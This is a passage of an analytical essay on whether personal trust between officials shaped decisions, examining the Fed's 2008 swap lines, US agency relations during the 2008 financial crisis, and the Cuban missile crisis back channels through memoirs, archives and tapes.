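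Yet Sheets said the Fed refused because the line would have been too small to restore confidence. Iceland had asked for $1–2 billion, about 1% of the roughly $170 billion its banks owed. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed that month.

Creditors also distrusted Oddsson because Iceland's banks were failing and his promises had not held. A governor who had never met him would have reached the same view from the same reports, so the distrust may simply have been a judgment based on the facts. Sweden finally let Iceland draw on an existing swap line once the IMF had agreed a programme and could supervise it, so the IMF's oversight apparently made up for the lost trust in Oddsson.

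New Zealand's swap line is hard to account for under almost any explanation. American banks had very little at stake there, and the committee approved a $15 billion line without discussing need or the country's central bank governor. (*Bankers' Trust* puts the line at $25 billion.) The staff presented it only as a companion to the lines for other small advanced economies.

### The exposure of American banks

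Most scholars who have studied the Fed's choices explain them by self-interest. If an American bank has lent heavily in a country and borrowers there run out of dollars, the bank loses money. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha (2010) found that, among emerging markets, the exposure of American banks was the most important factor in explaining which four got swap lines. J. Lawrence Broz (2015) likewise found that the Fed favoured countries where large American banks were heavily exposed. Daniel McDowell (2012) described the lines as a way for the United States to defend its own financial system.

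Sahasrabuddhe accepts that exposure is a key predictor but objects that it gets individual cases wrong. By this measure, India should have received a line and New Zealand should not have. Her objection is reasonable, but a statistical pattern can hold on average and still miss a few cases. The question is whether trust or something else explains the misses.

A simple model shows why this is so hard to settle. Let $p$ be the chance that the Fed grants a request, and suppose that

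$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bE + cT,$$

where $E$ is the exposure of American banks and $T$ is 1 if the governors trust each other and 0 if they don't. Take $c = 1$, purely as an illustration. A country that already had a 95% chance would rise to 98%, and one with a 1% chance would rise only to about 3%. A country with an even chance would rise from 50% to 73%.

Trust could therefore matter a good deal and still have almost no visible effect except in borderline cases. In the conclusion of *Bankers' Trust*, Sahasrabuddhe similarly writes that trust can sway decisions "on the margins" but won't be enough for a country that fails the main economic tests. But only a handful of cases were borderline, perhaps Mexico, Brazil, India and Chile, and four countries that also differ in size, location, bank ownership and politics are too few for a useful estimate of $c$.

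The regressions can't rule trust out either, because they don't measure it. Central bank governors from countries that do a lot of business with American banks probably also meet Fed officials more often, so some of the effect attributed to exposure may be due to trust. The samples are also small. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor in a model like this, and there were seven known refusals. Researchers can enlarge the sample by including countries that never asked for a line, but those countries reveal little about how the Fed treated requests.

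The timing of the trust ratings is a more serious problem. Nobody asked Fed officials in 2006 which governors they trusted most, and several of the governors hadn't yet taken office. The ratings come from interviews at least a decade later with people who knew who had got the money. An official who remembers approving Mexico's line may well remember Ortiz as a friend partly for that reason. Four of the eleven countries in the bottom two rows of the table succeeded. If officials had named exactly those four governors as the most trusted in 2006, the result would have been impressive even with this small sample, because the odds of it happening by luck are one in 330.

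### William Allen's criticism

William Allen, who reviewed *Bankers' Trust* for the Society of Professional Economists in July 2026, thinks that Sahasrabuddhe "consistently overstates her argument" by giving relationships too much credit and events too little. He accepts that knowing a counterpart reduces the risk that the person making a proposal has a hidden motive, doesn't understand it, or lacks the authority to carry it out. But he says the financial risk of a swap has little to do with the personalities of the people who arrange it.

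Sahasrabuddhe argues that in the 1920s Montagu Norman of the Bank of England obstructed a loan to Poland because he disliked the governor of the Bank of France. Allen replies that Norman disliked Poland itself, which he thought had no stable prospects, and that Poland got the money anyway. Sahasrabuddhe also suggests that central banks would have cooperated more closely in the 1930s if Benjamin Strong of the New York Fed had not died in 1928. Allen doubts this because the Depression discredited central bankers everywhere and finance ministries took over much of their work.

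Allen also has a simpler explanation for why central banks turned to each other in 2008. The Fed lent $530 billion through swaps that year, net of repayments, while the IMF lent $18 billion. He attributes the difference to procedure, because the IMF needs approval from a board that represents its member countries and had no suitable facility ready. But the IMF could act quickly when it had to. Sheets told the committee in October that the IMF had set up a new lending facility faster than he would have believed possible a week earlier.

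Allen gives great weight to individuals, and credits Bernanke with the foresight, courage and authority to expand the swap network quickly. Many of Sahasrabuddhe's interviewees said much the same, and some imagined how differently a Fed chair more worried about encouraging reckless banks would have acted. This is evidence that it mattered who led the Fed and what that person believed, rather than evidence that personal relationships mattered. Bernanke drew his lessons from studying the Great Depression, and would have brought them to the job even if he had never met King or Trichet.

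### The standing lines

The Fed worried about depending on particular people. In November 2009, Sheets proposed permanent lines with the central banks of the largest financial centres. He warned that in ten years "the folks in New York who did all the work" might have moved on, and that expanding a few existing lines would be easier than starting over. He wanted to include Canada and possibly Mexico, partly because leaving them out might strain relations.

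The committee made no decision then, but in October 2013 it unanimously approved standing lines with the ECB and the central banks of Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland. Sheets had left by then, and Mexico was no longer on the list. Fisher asked only that someone tell the Mexicans early, because they would be sensitive about being treated differently from Canada. Mexico's omission fits Sahasrabuddhe's view that a country can lose out when its friends leave, though Mexico was also a much smaller financial centre than the five that got lines.

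Covid-19 tested this in March 2020, when it set off another rush for dollars. By then Jerome Powell, a lawyer who had spent much of his career in private equity, chaired the Fed, and the governors who had arranged the 2008 lines had left office. One journalist observed that Powell's relationships with his foreign counterparts were not yet "battle tested". The Fed eased the terms of the five standing lines, and on 19 March it announced temporary lines with the nine other central banks it had helped in 2008.

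Sahasrabuddhe sees this as a success for the standing lines, which made Powell's relationships much less important. The nine temporary lines are harder for her theory to explain. They had expired a decade earlier, so the Fed had to set them up again under new leaders, and it chose the same nine countries. If trust between governors had largely determined which countries got lines in 2008, new governors should have produced at least a slightly different list.

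In 2020, however, the Fed had old contracts to copy and a record of borrowers who had repaid. In 2009 Sheets doubted that the countries on the old list would have much of a claim after eight or ten years, but they evidently did. A friendship that helped Mexico get a swap line in 2008 could therefore still have been helping it in 2020, after the friends had left.

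## Memoirs and inquiries on the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC in 2008

The officials who managed the crisis at home had to deal with one another whether or not they got on, whereas the Fed could choose which foreign central banks to lend dollars to. Bernanke, Geithner and Henry Paulson worked closely together. Paulson, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, had become Treasury secretary in July 2006. Sheila Bair chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and handles failed banks, and she often learned late what the other three were planning. All four wrote memoirs, and the three men also wrote a joint account, *Firefighting* (2019), which Bair joked was an attempt to "get their story straight".

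### Old acquaintances and new colleagues

Paulson's working relationships with Bernanke and Geithner were only about a year old when the crisis began in August 2007. According to NBC News' *Three men forge response to economic crisis*, his predecessor, John Snow, saw Bernanke mainly at formal weekly breakfasts and rarely spoke to Geithner. Paulson phoned both of them at all hours. Their offices were the same under both secretaries, so the closer contact seems to have been Paulson's doing.

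Some of this was deliberate preparation. Paulson's spokeswoman, Michele Davis, told PBS that he urged planning for a crisis at his first economic meeting with President Bush. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, a group interview held about ten years after the crisis, Paulson said the planners had never considered the short-term lending markets where the panic later broke out. But he thought the work was very valuable because it got the institutions used to working together. This supports the building claim, though Paulson was judging his own programme.

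Bair had known Geithner since the early 1990s, when he worked for the Treasury in Tokyo and took her to a sushi lunch. In the Miller Center's *Sheila Bair Oral History*, she says she had great relationships with the other officials until they began to disagree. She opposed the generous terms of many bank rescues, and thinks the others resented her for warning about bad mortgages before they did. She also suspects that her sex played a part, and says Paulson told her that Geithner expected the FDIC to take orders. Their slight acquaintance was little help, as Nowell and Steelman also found among the disaster leaders they studied.

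The law gave each agency different powers. In an emergency the Fed could lend to firms that weren't banks, but only against good collateral. The Treasury needed Congress's permission to invest public money in a bank. The FDIC could sell a failed bank, but normally had to choose the option that cost its insurance fund least.

An exception allowed the FDIC to spend more if a failure threatened the whole financial system. According to the FDIC's *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program*, this required the support of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president, and of two-thirds of both the FDIC's and the Fed's boards. Bair had one of five votes on the FDIC's board, so she and one ally could block it, however well the three men got on.

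### Bear Stearns

On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, officials learned that the investment bank Bear Stearns was running out of cash. Before dawn on Friday, Geithner, Bernanke and Paulson settled on an emergency loan in a conference call, and by Sunday evening JPMorgan had agreed to buy the firm with the Fed's help. Paulson recalls that the three were in "immediate agreement" throughout the crisis that they shouldn't let any important institution fail.

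The close relationship probably saved time, because the three already knew they could trust each other. But they also all feared a wider collapse, and strangers with that fear might have agreed almost as fast. The rescue itself depended on a buyer. Paulson says the Fed's loan barely kept Bear Stearns going until the weekend, and that the sale worked only because JPMorgan guaranteed the firm's debts.

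Paulson and Bernanke then asked Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, whether Congress would give them more power to deal with failing investment banks. Paulson had worked with Frank since 2006. Frank said they would get it only if they warned Congress that Lehman was about to fail with catastrophic results, but a public warning would have caused Lehman to fail. The relationship got them a candid answer but no new power. In *The Financial Crisis*, Swagel (2009) draws on his experience as a senior Treasury official and also names the lack of legal authority and a reluctant Congress among the main constraints.

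### Barclays and the Lehman weekend

Officials had plenty of warning about Lehman. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) includes in its chronology of internal emails a June 2008 New York Fed report that the French bank Natixis was ending all its business with Lehman. By Friday 12 September Lehman was close to bankruptcy. According to CNNMoney's *Three days that shook the world* (2008), Paulson told the heads of the big Wall Street firms that there would be no government bailout and that they had 48 hours to find a private solution.

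The only serious buyer left was the British bank Barclays. Other banks agreed to take $40 billion of Lehman's worst assets, but Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's debts, so someone else had to guarantee them in the meantime. Naked Capitalism's *John Cassidy’s Shot at Bernanke’s Lehman Testimony Goes Wide of the Mark* (2010) points out that JPMorgan had not needed such a vote to guarantee Bear Stearns.

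British and American officials were in touch all weekend:

- On Friday Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, phoned Paulson with concerns about the purchase. This comes from Paulson's own memoir, as reported in City A.M.'s *Darling blamed for Lehman fall*.
- On Saturday Hector Sants, who ran Britain's financial regulator, and John Varley, the chief executive of Barclays, agreed that no deal was possible without an American guarantee, the Taipei Times (2009) reports. Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* says the two men spoke every thirty minutes.
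- Callum McCarthy, the regulator's chairman, then phoned Geithner to make the same condition "absolutely crystal clear", according to Channel 4.
- At about 9:45 on Sunday morning in New York, after speaking to Darling and the regulator, Paulson told Lehman's president that the deal was off, according to CNNMoney's *A flag on the play*.

All this contact did not change British minds or give the Americans an accurate picture. Paulson told the Miller Center that his team went to bed on Saturday believing they had nearly saved Lehman, and that he later felt "greatly misled". His account is hard to reconcile with Darling's call on Friday. Some senior British sources wondered whether Bob Diamond, the Barclays executive who wanted the deal, had played down London's doubts. If so, the Americans may have relied too heavily on the person most eager to agree with them.

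A closer relationship at the top probably wouldn't have helped. Paulson knew the prime minister, Gordon Brown, very well, but is certain that even a call from Bush would have made no difference, because leaders don't do what they believe is against their interests. Paulson has a reason to make this claim, since he didn't ask Bush to call. But the British had asked for the same guarantee all along, and they had good reason to fear that Lehman's losses would cause Barclays to fail too.

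Contact with Japan had a better result a few weeks later. The Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ wanted to invest in Morgan Stanley but feared that a later American rescue would wipe out its stake. Paulson's deputy for international affairs, David McCormick, worked with the Japanese finance minister, and Paulson wrote the minister a letter to get the deal through. Mitsubishi already wanted to buy and needed reassurance, whereas the British had wanted a guarantee that the Americans wouldn't give.

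Whether US officials could have given a guarantee remains disputed. Paulson and Bernanke say the Fed had no legal way to save Lehman without a buyer. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report concluded that officials relied on this explanation after the fact and had also worried about political reaction and about encouraging other firms to take risks. Paulson himself describes refusing public money as a tactic to make the private banks pay. On either view, a guarantee would have helped the Barclays deal more than further personal contact.

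### Washington Mutual and Wachovia

Regulators closed Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, on Thursday 25 September, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan. Depositors lost nothing, but the bank's bondholders lost money. Geithner later called imposing those losses a serious mistake that frightened lenders away from other banks.

Bair says she told Paulson and Donald Kohn of the plan beforehand and neither objected. Geithner was apparently furious, but he complained to others, not to her. If she remembers correctly, this is the clearest harm from their cold relationship, because a warning from the president of the New York Fed never reached her. But it might not have changed her decision, since protecting the bondholders would probably have required the FDIC to use its emergency exception for the first time.

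Bair defends the decision by noting that the stock market rose the next day. But shares of Wachovia, another large bank with bad mortgages, fell 27% that same day, and the Commission's report describes depositors and lenders pulling out. Bair replies that they left because of Wachovia's own loans. Both explanations can be true, since the loans made Wachovia weak and its lenders had just seen at Washington Mutual what they could lose.

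Over the weekend Bair heard from Robert Steel, Wachovia's chief executive and a former Treasury official she knew. He expected to sell the bank to Wells Fargo without public help, so she told the other regulators to "stand down". Meanwhile, Citigroup had asked the New York Fed about buying Wachovia with the FDIC's support. Bair says she learned of this only on a conference call on Saturday morning. Wells Fargo then pulled out. She suspects it had heard that public money might be available.

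After an all-night auction, the FDIC chose Citigroup on Monday because its bid would cost the insurance fund less. David Wessel's *In Fed We Trust* (2009) confirms that Bernanke and Geithner pressed the FDIC to use the emergency exception for this sale. Bair considers Wessel close to Geithner and complains that he never interviewed her, so his agreement with her account on this point is more convincing.

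A few days later Wells Fargo offered to buy all of Wachovia with no help from the FDIC. Bair told Wells Fargo's chairman to put the offer in writing, and Wachovia's board accepted it that night. Geithner was angry that the government was abandoning a deal it had approved. Bair answered that only the Fed could stop the Wells Fargo deal, which the Fed then allowed to go ahead.

This spared the FDIC a large risk, but Bair's resistance to Geithner was only part of the reason. Citigroup still hadn't signed a final contract, and a tax ruling on 30 September had made Wachovia's losses more valuable to a buyer. Bair's contacts had also proved unreliable, since the sale Steel expected on Sunday fell through.

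### The October guarantees and capital injections

By October banks had almost stopped lending to one another, and European governments were preparing to guarantee their banks' debts. Paulson called Bair to his office without telling her why. Bernanke was there, and Geithner was on a speakerphone. They gave her a script to read to the press, which announced that the FDIC would guarantee the debts of the big financial firms. She refused to read it, and wrote in her memoir, "It was an ambush", as Insurance Journal (2012) reports.

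According to the FDIC history, the agencies then negotiated for about ten days, mostly over the weekend of 11 and 12 October, and agreed by the 13th. They argued over fees, whether lenders should bear 10% of any loss, and whether to cover existing debt. Covering existing debt would have been a windfall for investors who already held it. The history bases its account of these arguments on the memoirs of Bair, Geithner and Bernanke, so it can't be used to settle whose account of the meetings is right.

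Both sides compromised in the published final terms. The guarantee covered only new debt, as Bair wanted, but it also covered the companies that own banks, and lenders bore none of the losses. Bair says the original plan was to charge nothing, but the FDIC (2008) announced a fee of 0.75% a year. At that rate, $350 billion of debt, roughly the programme's peak, would bring in about $2.6 billion a year. The fees far exceeded the programme's losses.

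Comparing the ten days with the weekend it took to rescue Bear Stearns is unfair to Bair, because the FDIC had never guaranteed this kind of debt and the programme needed formal votes at two agencies. But the three men could have avoided some of the delay by bringing her in while they were drafting the plan, so that bargaining could start before the script was written.

The capital injections needed less negotiation because Congress had passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) on 3 October, after the House first voted it down. The Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept a combined $125 billion. According to Banking Exchange, Bair wondered whether all nine needed help, because officials had so little detail about each bank.

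Paulson had said publicly that he would use the money to buy bad assets, so he had to ask Bush to accept a reversal. Bush agreed at once. Paulson credits having had a year to get to know the president before the crisis. This is plausible, since Bush disliked government ownership of banks and had to take Paulson's judgement largely on trust, though Bush also had few alternatives by then.

### Speed without the FDIC

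The close group acted fastest on 18 September, when investors were fleeing money market funds, which many people use like bank accounts. Bush liked the idea of a guarantee, and Paulson stepped out of the meeting to order an announcement that day. Nobody had worked out the effect on banks or consulted Bair, which would have taken one call. She says that large depositors began moving their money into the funds because the new guarantee had no limit and deposit insurance did. After speaking with her by phone, Paulson limited the guarantee to money already in the funds.

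By Bair's account, Paulson and Bernanke also left her out when they worked on the TARP bill with Congress, and Geithner had little to do with it. To win votes, the bill's backers raised the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000, and lawmakers assumed that she had asked for the increase. She wanted an unlimited guarantee for the accounts that businesses and towns use to pay their bills, because small banks were losing those deposits. The FDIC's history confirms that the FDIC had proposed this guarantee weeks earlier. The agencies did not adopt it until October, and it eventually covered more than $800 billion. But the history attributes the earlier refusal to a general worry about encouraging risk, so better personal relations might not have produced the guarantee any sooner.

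According to Bair, Paulson later admitted that she improved the plans when he included her. She did so because she knew things about ordinary banks that the others didn't. A friendlier FDIC chair with the same knowledge could have made the same corrections sooner, but might also have read out the script. Paulson and Bernanke left Bair out of work on the TARP bill, for which they didn't need her agency's votes. In October the three men had to listen to her because they needed those votes.

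## Archives and tapes on the Cuban missile crisis back channels

Paulson, Bernanke and Bair quarrelled, but they worked for the same government and all wanted the banks to survive, whereas the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 tested personal ties between enemies. American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on Monday 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade. On Friday the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a private letter implying that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot. On Sunday Khrushchev announced he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade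 and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters.

Messages passed through at least four channels, which differed in how well the people knew each other and in who had authorised them to speak. Historians can check the participants' later claims unusually well because Kennedy secretly taped meetings of ExComm, his committee of senior advisers, and Russian archives have since released diplomats' cables and notes of the Soviet leadership's discussions.

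### Robert Kennedy and Georgi Bolshakov

The friendliest channel was between Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked as the embassy's press attaché. Frank Holeman, a New York reporter and a friend of Bolshakov's, introduced them in May 1961. According to Time, they met more than 40 times in 15 months. In Gateway to Russia's *How Kennedy & Khrushchev’s secret correspondence saved the world*, one of Robert Kennedy's sons remembers Bolshakov teaching the children Cossack dancing at home, though the family knew he was a spy.

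Robert Kennedy and Bolshakov each valued the other's connections. Bolshakov recalled that Kennedy said at their first meeting that he knew about Bolshakov's links to Khrushchev's circle, according to Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), an extract from a column by the journalist Evan Thomas. The Atlantic Council recounts that Kennedy took no notes and reported to the president only by word of mouth, so historians can reconstruct the conversations only in part.

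The channel's one clear success came in June 1962, when Khrushchev asked Kennedy through Bolshakov to withdraw about 5,000 American troops from Thailand, and Kennedy agreed. The notes to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) describe this exchange.

That summer and autumn, however, Bolshakov also passed on assurances that Khrushchev would not send offensive weapons to Cuba. Jewish World Review dates one to 5 October, less than two weeks before American planes photographed the missiles. Bolshakov's friendliness did not make his government's messages any more truthful. According to the notes to Dobrynin's cable of 5 November 1962, the Kennedys concluded that Moscow had used him to mislead them, and the channel ended.

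Before it ended, the channel may have made the crisis worse. On 23 October Holeman and another journalist, Charles Bartlett, each met Bolshakov on Robert Kennedy's behalf. Bolshakov's reports to Moscow suggest that both floated an exchange of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) makes a good case that the president had not authorised this. The day before, the president had said he would negotiate about Turkey only after the Soviets had agreed to leave Cuba. On the evening of the meetings, he secretly recorded a conversation in which Robert Kennedy told him about them but didn't mention any such offer. The journalists may have garbled a two-stage proposal, or Bolshakov may have misunderstood it.

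The American Interest argues that Bolshakov's report, together with a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann proposing the same exchange, probably helped prompt Khrushchev's public demand on Saturday. Thomas's column treats the same conversations more kindly, as the first hint of a way out. Some Soviet testimony points to Lippmann alone. Anastas Mikoyan, one of Khrushchev's closest colleagues, told the Cubans in November that Soviet leaders had not thought of the Turkish bases until Lippmann raised them. But Mikoyan was then hiding the secret agreement about Turkey from the Cubans, so he had a reason not to be frank.

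### John Scali and Aleksandr Feklisov

John Scali, an ABC News correspondent, had been meeting Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's Washington station chief, for over a year. They were less close than Kennedy and Bolshakov. Scali told the FBI about the meetings from the start, and Feklisov regarded him as an intelligence contact.

Scali and Feklisov had lunch on Friday 26 October, and each later said that the other had been frightened and had suggested a settlement. In Scali's version, Feklisov proposed that the Soviet Union dismantle its bases under United Nations supervision, that Cuba promise never to accept offensive weapons, and that the United States pledge not to invade. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, took this for the first concrete Soviet offer, and ExComm used it to interpret Khrushchev's vaguer letter, which arrived later that day. That evening Scali went back to tell Feklisov that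 the American government saw "real possibilities" in the idea.

The Soviet government had made no such offer. In *Using KGB Documents*, Fursenko and Naftali traced Feklisov's cables through the agency's files and found no sign that Moscow had told him to propose anything. He had to explain to his superiors who Scali was. He waited until about midnight to send his report, which reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. local time on Saturday. Deciphering and summarising it took an hour, and it then sat in the KGB chairman's office for another four. By the time the foreign ministry received it, Khrushchev had already sent his demand about Turkey. Feklisov met Scali again on Saturday, but his report on that meeting reached the ministry an hour after Khrushchev had publicly agreed to withdraw the missiles.

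So President Kennedy believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, but Khrushchev knew nothing of the talks. The mistake probably did little harm, because the supposed offer happened to resemble Khrushchev's real position. Notes in the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962) show that on Thursday he had told the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, that they might have to dismantle the missiles in return for an American guarantee not to attack Cuba. If his position had been different, the Americans would have relied on an offer that nobody in Moscow had made.

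Feklisov's memoirs don't help settle who proposed what. He denied that he or Scali had discussed a way out of the crisis at lunch, but his own cable from the time describes Scali doing so.

### Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy had known Dobrynin for less time than he had known Bolshakov, and was much less friendly with him. Kennedy and Dobrynin had met by early September, when Dobrynin assured him that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba that could reach the United States. On the night of 23 October Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy and accused the Soviets of deceiving the president.

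Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that he had come on his own initiative, but in *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) he told his brother that he had made his points "as you suggested". Dobrynin told the foreign ministry in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962) that the visit left a "somewhat strange impression", because Kennedy had talked about hurt feelings and hardly at all about a settlement. He still suggested using Kennedy to pass Khrushchev's thoughts to the president.

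By Saturday evening, Robert Kennedy clearly had the authority to speak for the president. The president had discussed the message with eight advisers, including his brother, and Kennedy told Dobrynin that he was laying out the situation as the president saw it. In a collection published by the National Security Archive, the historian James Hershberg compared Dobrynin's cable about their meeting with the participants' memoirs. According to the cable, Kennedy warned that the generals were pressing for a military response to the loss of the U-2, that the government was ready to bomb the missile bases if necessary, and that the Soviet Union would then surely hit back in Europe. He wanted an answer the next day, but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy said the president could remove the missiles there within four or five months if nobody mentioned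 it in public.

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, whose comments Hershberg includes, found Kennedy's candour remarkable. A government trying to frighten an opponent doesn't normally admit that it expects heavy retaliation. They also note that Kennedy's earlier meetings with Dobrynin had sometimes turned into shouting matches, but this time he kept his temper and confided in the ambassador. Dobrynin wrote that he had never seen Kennedy so upset. The danger seems to have prompted this frankness, since there was little earlier warmth between them to explain it.

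Khrushchev's acceptance came about fourteen hours after Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin began. Lebow and Stein credit the mixture of threat and concession that Kennedy delivered, but they wrote in 1994, before historians could read the Presidium's notes for that Sunday. In the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), the decision to dismantle the missiles appears near the top, with Khrushchev already dictating his letter to President Kennedy. Dobrynin's report comes up only in the continuation of the Presidium meeting. The notes are brief and don't give times, but the American Interest also concludes that Khrushchev had made his basic decision before the cable arrived. If so, the meeting with Dobrynin hurried Khrushchev and perhaps made the decision easier to accept, but didn't cause it.

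### The promise about Turkey

President Kennedy had tried to get the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey the year before because they had little military value. The historian Sheldon Stern describes the taped discussions about them in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*. When Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal on Saturday, Kennedy told his advisers that to most people it would "look like a very fair trade". He didn't want to start a war over missiles he had no use for. Almost all of the advisers opposed him because they thought abandoning an ally under threat would damage NATO.

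Rusk suggested the compromise of telling Dobrynin privately that the missiles would go once the crisis was over, with no public bargain. The president and Rusk also prepared a fallback, in which the UN secretary-general would propose the exchange as his own idea. Rusk kept this plan secret for more than 25 years.

Robert Kennedy's and Dobrynin's records differ on whether the promise was a deal. On Monday 29 October, Dobrynin brought Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that put the understanding in writing, and Kennedy gave it back the next day. In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could never be any deal about Turkey. In Dobrynin's cable about the same conversation, Kennedy confirms the understanding but refuses to sign anything because such a letter could ruin his political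 career.

Dobrynin's version is more believable. Kennedy's own memorandum repeats the timetable of four or five months, an odd detail if nothing had been promised, and he had a strong reason to leave no record of a bargain. He told Dobrynin that the missiles in Cuba had brought suspicion even into confidential channels, so he could offer only his word, and he reminded him that the president had kept his oral promise about Thailand. Bolshakov had carried the request that led to that promise, and the fact that it was kept was still useful to Dobrynin after Kennedy's friendship with Bolshakov had ended.

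The Kennedys hid the promise at once. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts that within hours of Khrushchev's announcement, the president told three of his predecessors that he had rejected the exchange. In December the Saturday Evening Post printed an insider account that praised the president's nerve and made Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, look weak, according to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022). Charles Bartlett, who co-wrote the Post article, had apparently suggested the same exchange to Bolshakov in October.

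The article also introduced the "Trollope ploy", named after a plot device of the novelist Anthony Trollope in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a proposal of marriage. In this story, Robert Kennedy cleverly suggested ignoring Khrushchev's second letter and accepting the first. He took credit for the idea in his memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969). In Stern's account of the tapes, however, the president insisted all day that he could not ignore a public offer. He agreed to try the first letter mainly to satisfy his advisers, while pursuing the exchange without telling most of them. One aide who read a draft of the memoir told Robert Kennedy, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis", Stern writes in another piece for History News Network.

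Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, edited *Thirteen Days* after Robert Kennedy's death. When Dobrynin pressed him at a 1989 conference in Moscow, Sorensen admitted that Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that Turkey was part of the deal and that he had cut the passage. Even honest recollections are unreliable on details. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remembered nine people in the room when the president approved the message to Dobrynin, while Sorensen spoke of six and Rusk named five.

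### The leaders' letters

Kennedy and Khrushchev had met only once, at Vienna in June 1961, but they wrote to each other throughout the crisis. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) counts ten letters. The letters were less personal than they look. Stern points out that a committee wrote Kennedy's, and Khrushchev dictated and discussed at least some of his in front of the Presidium. The letters carried more authority than any conversation between go-betweens. That also made them unsuitable for anything a leader might later need to deny, and none of the ten mentions the promise about Turkey.

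The letters were also slow. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took most of a working day to reach Washington. The next day, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), the Presidium decided to broadcast his new letter on the radio at 5 p.m. Kennedy learned of it from a news report during a meeting. Broadcasting saved hours, but Turkey heard the demand at the same time, and Khrushchev could no longer drop it quietly. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963 partly because they had lacked a channel that was both fast and private.

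Before October, President Kennedy seems to have thought that he and Khrushchev understood each other. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that his brother had felt a "mutual trust and confidence" between them. He said the president had relied partly on Soviet assurances when he told Americans that the weapons in Cuba were defensive and took a milder line than his Republican critics. Robert Kennedy was trying to make the Soviets feel guilty, so he may have exaggerated. If he was right, the relationship did harm before the crisis began, because it made the president slower to suspect the missiles.

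### Llewellyn Thompson's knowledge of Khrushchev

Knowing an adversary's leader personally can help even when the relationship isn't used as a back channel. Llewellyn Thompson, who had just spent five years as ambassador in Moscow, sat with ExComm during the crisis. *Tommy Thompson, Kremlinologist* (Thompson and Thompson, 2018) describes how well he knew Khrushchev. Khrushchev once invited Thompson and his wife to an ice show, took them to dinner at the interval and never went back to his seat. Rusk called Thompson "our Russian in the room". In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Sorensen said Thompson was there because he knew Khrushchev.

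On Saturday afternoon the president said he would probably have to give up the missiles in Turkey. Thompson answered, "I don't agree, Mr. President", and argued that Khrushchev could still accept a promise not to invade, because he could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba. Many accounts say that Thompson's knowledge of Khrushchev prevented a war at that moment.

Thompson and Thompson are Llewellyn Thompson's daughters, and their portrait of him is affectionate. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a short note on the Trollope ploy, they report that Sorensen, shortly before he died, told them it was their father's idea to answer Khrushchev's first letter. They make the fair point that many conversations took place away from the microphones. Stern accepts that Thompson argued for the idea but finds no evidence on the tapes that he convinced Kennedy, who kept predicting that Khrushchev would raise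 Turkey again. Kennedy then offered the concession that Thompson had opposed.

Thompson's forecast looks better now than it did in the taped discussions. If the Presidium agreed to remove the missiles before it discussed Dobrynin's cable, Khrushchev settled without knowing that he would get any concession on Turkey, as Thompson had predicted. Given what was at stake, the president's offer on Turkey was still a sensible precaution in case Thompson was wrong.

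Thompson's record elsewhere is mixed. He had a long farewell talk with Khrushchev while Soviet missiles were on their way to Cuba. Khrushchev mentioned ships going to Cuba and complained about American bases around the Soviet Union, but Thompson didn't guess that he was sending missiles. Once the missiles were found, Thompson decided that Khrushchev's real aim was West Berlin, and the president adopted this view, according to H-Diplo/ISSF. In the Presidium's notes for 25 October, Khrushchev talks about protecting Cuba and doesn't mention Berlin, though he was explaining a retreat to his colleagues and might not have given his original motive.

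### Ties, authority and fear

The oldest and friendliest back channel carried false assurances and then an offer the president had apparently not approved. The successful meeting was between two men who had known each other for a short time and often argued. This is some evidence against the claim that earlier friendships are decisive in a crisis.

Dobrynin's position and the message he was given explain better than honesty why he succeeded where Bolshakov failed. As ambassador, he reported straight to the foreign ministry and the leadership, and on Saturday Robert Kennedy had a message for him that the president had approved. Like Bolshakov, Dobrynin had given Kennedy false assurances, though Kennedy seems to have accepted that he hadn't known the truth. Feklisov, by contrast, had no instructions and was reporting on a source his superiors didn't know, and his cable was held up for hours.

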